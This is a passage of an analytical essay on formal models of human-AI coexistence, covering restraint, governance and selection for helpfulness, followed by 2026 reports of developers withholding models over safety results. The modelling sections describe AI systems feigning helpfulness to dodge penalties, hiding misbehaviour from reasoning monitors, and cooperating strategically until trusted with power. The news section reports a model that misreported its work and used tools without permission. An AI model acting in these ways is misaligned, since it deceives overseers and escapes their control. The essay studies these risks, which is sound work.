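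Under the rule of motion, society moves toward what is good for the whole, but the two sides may have other incentives. Suppose each act of restraint lowers the payoff of the side that shows it by 1 and raises the other side's payoff by 2. Each act raises the combined payoff by 1, so under this rule, society would move toward full restraint. But if the two sides meet only once, neither has a reason to show any.

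Foresight could give humans and AI a reason for restraint if they meet repeatedly. When both show restraint, each gets 1 per period. A side that stops gets 2 once, and then nothing if the other side stops as well. Both can therefore sustain restraint if their discount factors are at least 0.5. This fails if the side that stops first can use its gain to escape the punishment, as a much stronger AI side might. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model leaves out strategic adaptation and hidden information.

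Governance is also an external input to the model. When Chakraborty removes governance, an index of coexistence falls from 0.99 to 0.32, and when there is too much, the index falls to 0.35. If companies knew this, some would lobby for less governance than the society needs, and anxious voters might demand more. A model that included these companies and voters would have to explain why governance ends up at the right level.

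*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) assumes natural selection instead of choice. AI systems multiply when people deploy and copy them, and a system that spends resources on helping humans has fewer left for growth. But sometimes a shared failure disables many copies at once. If humans mainly restore the systems that helped them, helpfulness works like insurance against these failures. The model's variables are the sizes of the human and AI populations and the share of AI activity that helps humans.

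If humans restore only helpful AI systems and AI systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours devoting a share p/c of AI activity to helping humans, up to a maximum of 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, and c is the share of resources that helping uses. If p is 10 percent and c is 20 percent, half of AI activity helps humans. That share falls to 5 percent if AI systems can restore themselves half as well as humans can restore them, and to zero if they can do so about 56 percent as well.

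So a mixed state can last for a while even if nobody plans it, and then fail as AI systems become more independent. Humans who foresaw this would want to keep checking which systems help them. But the person who checks bears the burden, while everyone may share the benefit. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours humans who leave the checking to others. Rational people who understood the model would also have an incentive to do this.

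### When AI systems see further, move faster or hide what they expect

AI systems may be able to change much faster than people. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 generations of AI systems pass in one human generation. In their example, people stop favouring helpful systems, helping uses 5 percent of resources, and 50 AI generations pass in each human one. The ratio of helpful to self-serving systems then falls by a factor of about 13 per human generation. If 99 percent of systems are helpful at first, the share falls to 88 percent after one human generation, 37 percent after two and 4 percent after three. People who waited for a clear decline before responding would have little time left.

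If AI systems also see further ahead than humans, a fight may become less likely while humans lose more. In the two-period example of preventive attack, a myopic declining side kept the peace but ended up worse off. An AI system that foresaw a shift in its favour would have reason to keep humans from noticing it. But in the bargaining model where each side's odds of winning equal its share, how fast the conceding side loses its share depends only on its own patience, so humans could slow their losses by becoming more patient, even if the AI systems looked much further ahead.

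Concealment can arise without any foresight. Lo and Zhao describe a period when humans slow the spread of AI systems they judge to be self-serving, but misjudge 10 percent of cases. Helping humans reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help by 15 percent, and escaping human control by 20 percent. If the penalty is below about 12 percent of a system's growth, openly self-serving systems spread fastest. Between 12 and 56 percent, helpful systems do. Above 56 percent, pretenders do, because humans sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake but never catch pretenders. A harsher penalty can therefore make AI systems look more helpful while they become less so. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

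A forward-looking AI system that expects to grow stronger also has reason to cooperate for now. The numbers from the delegation case can illustrate this in reverse. Cooperating reduces the AI system's payoff by 1 per period, but from the tenth period on it gains 3 per period, because humans have come to trust it with more power. If its discount factor is above about 0.90, it cooperates from the start, whatever it plans to do with that power. A researcher who fitted a model to the early periods would conclude that the mixed state was stable.

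### Did developers respond in time in 2026?

Some developers and their employees did act or raise concerns before the public saw any harm. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had been planned for October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026) attributes the decision to two areas where the model did worse than its predecessor, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes continued with a task or used outside tools without asking permission.

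In this case, OpenAI gave up a product because of test results. But a company that thought only about its next few months might have done the same, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work. The release would soon have hurt OpenAI itself, so we can learn little from the decision about how the company would treat a loss that came years later and fell mostly on others. OpenAI also kept developing AI. Zeff reports that it turned to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

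Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These employees know the technology well, so their doubts are evidence that someone is looking ahead. Those doubts are weaker evidence about what the companies will do, because most employees don't make those decisions. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. If the strongest models stay inside companies, governments and rivals will find it harder to judge how quickly power is shifting.

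According to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower AI development. Yet at the end of that month OpenAI was still planning more capable models. The many firms in the delegation case would behave this way if they foresaw the loss and could not avert it alone. But a public appeal is easy to make, even for a company that expects no limit to be imposed. Accepting an enforceable limit that drove away customers would be much better evidence that a company foresaw the loss.

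All of these events took place within a few months and involved a few companies that could still switch off their own models. A claim about an attractor or an absorbing state concerns what happens over decades, possibly after the companies have lost that ability. Prompt responses to bad results do not rule out a long decline. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate less whenever the AI does worse than they would, but they can still lose all their skill if it does better for long enough.
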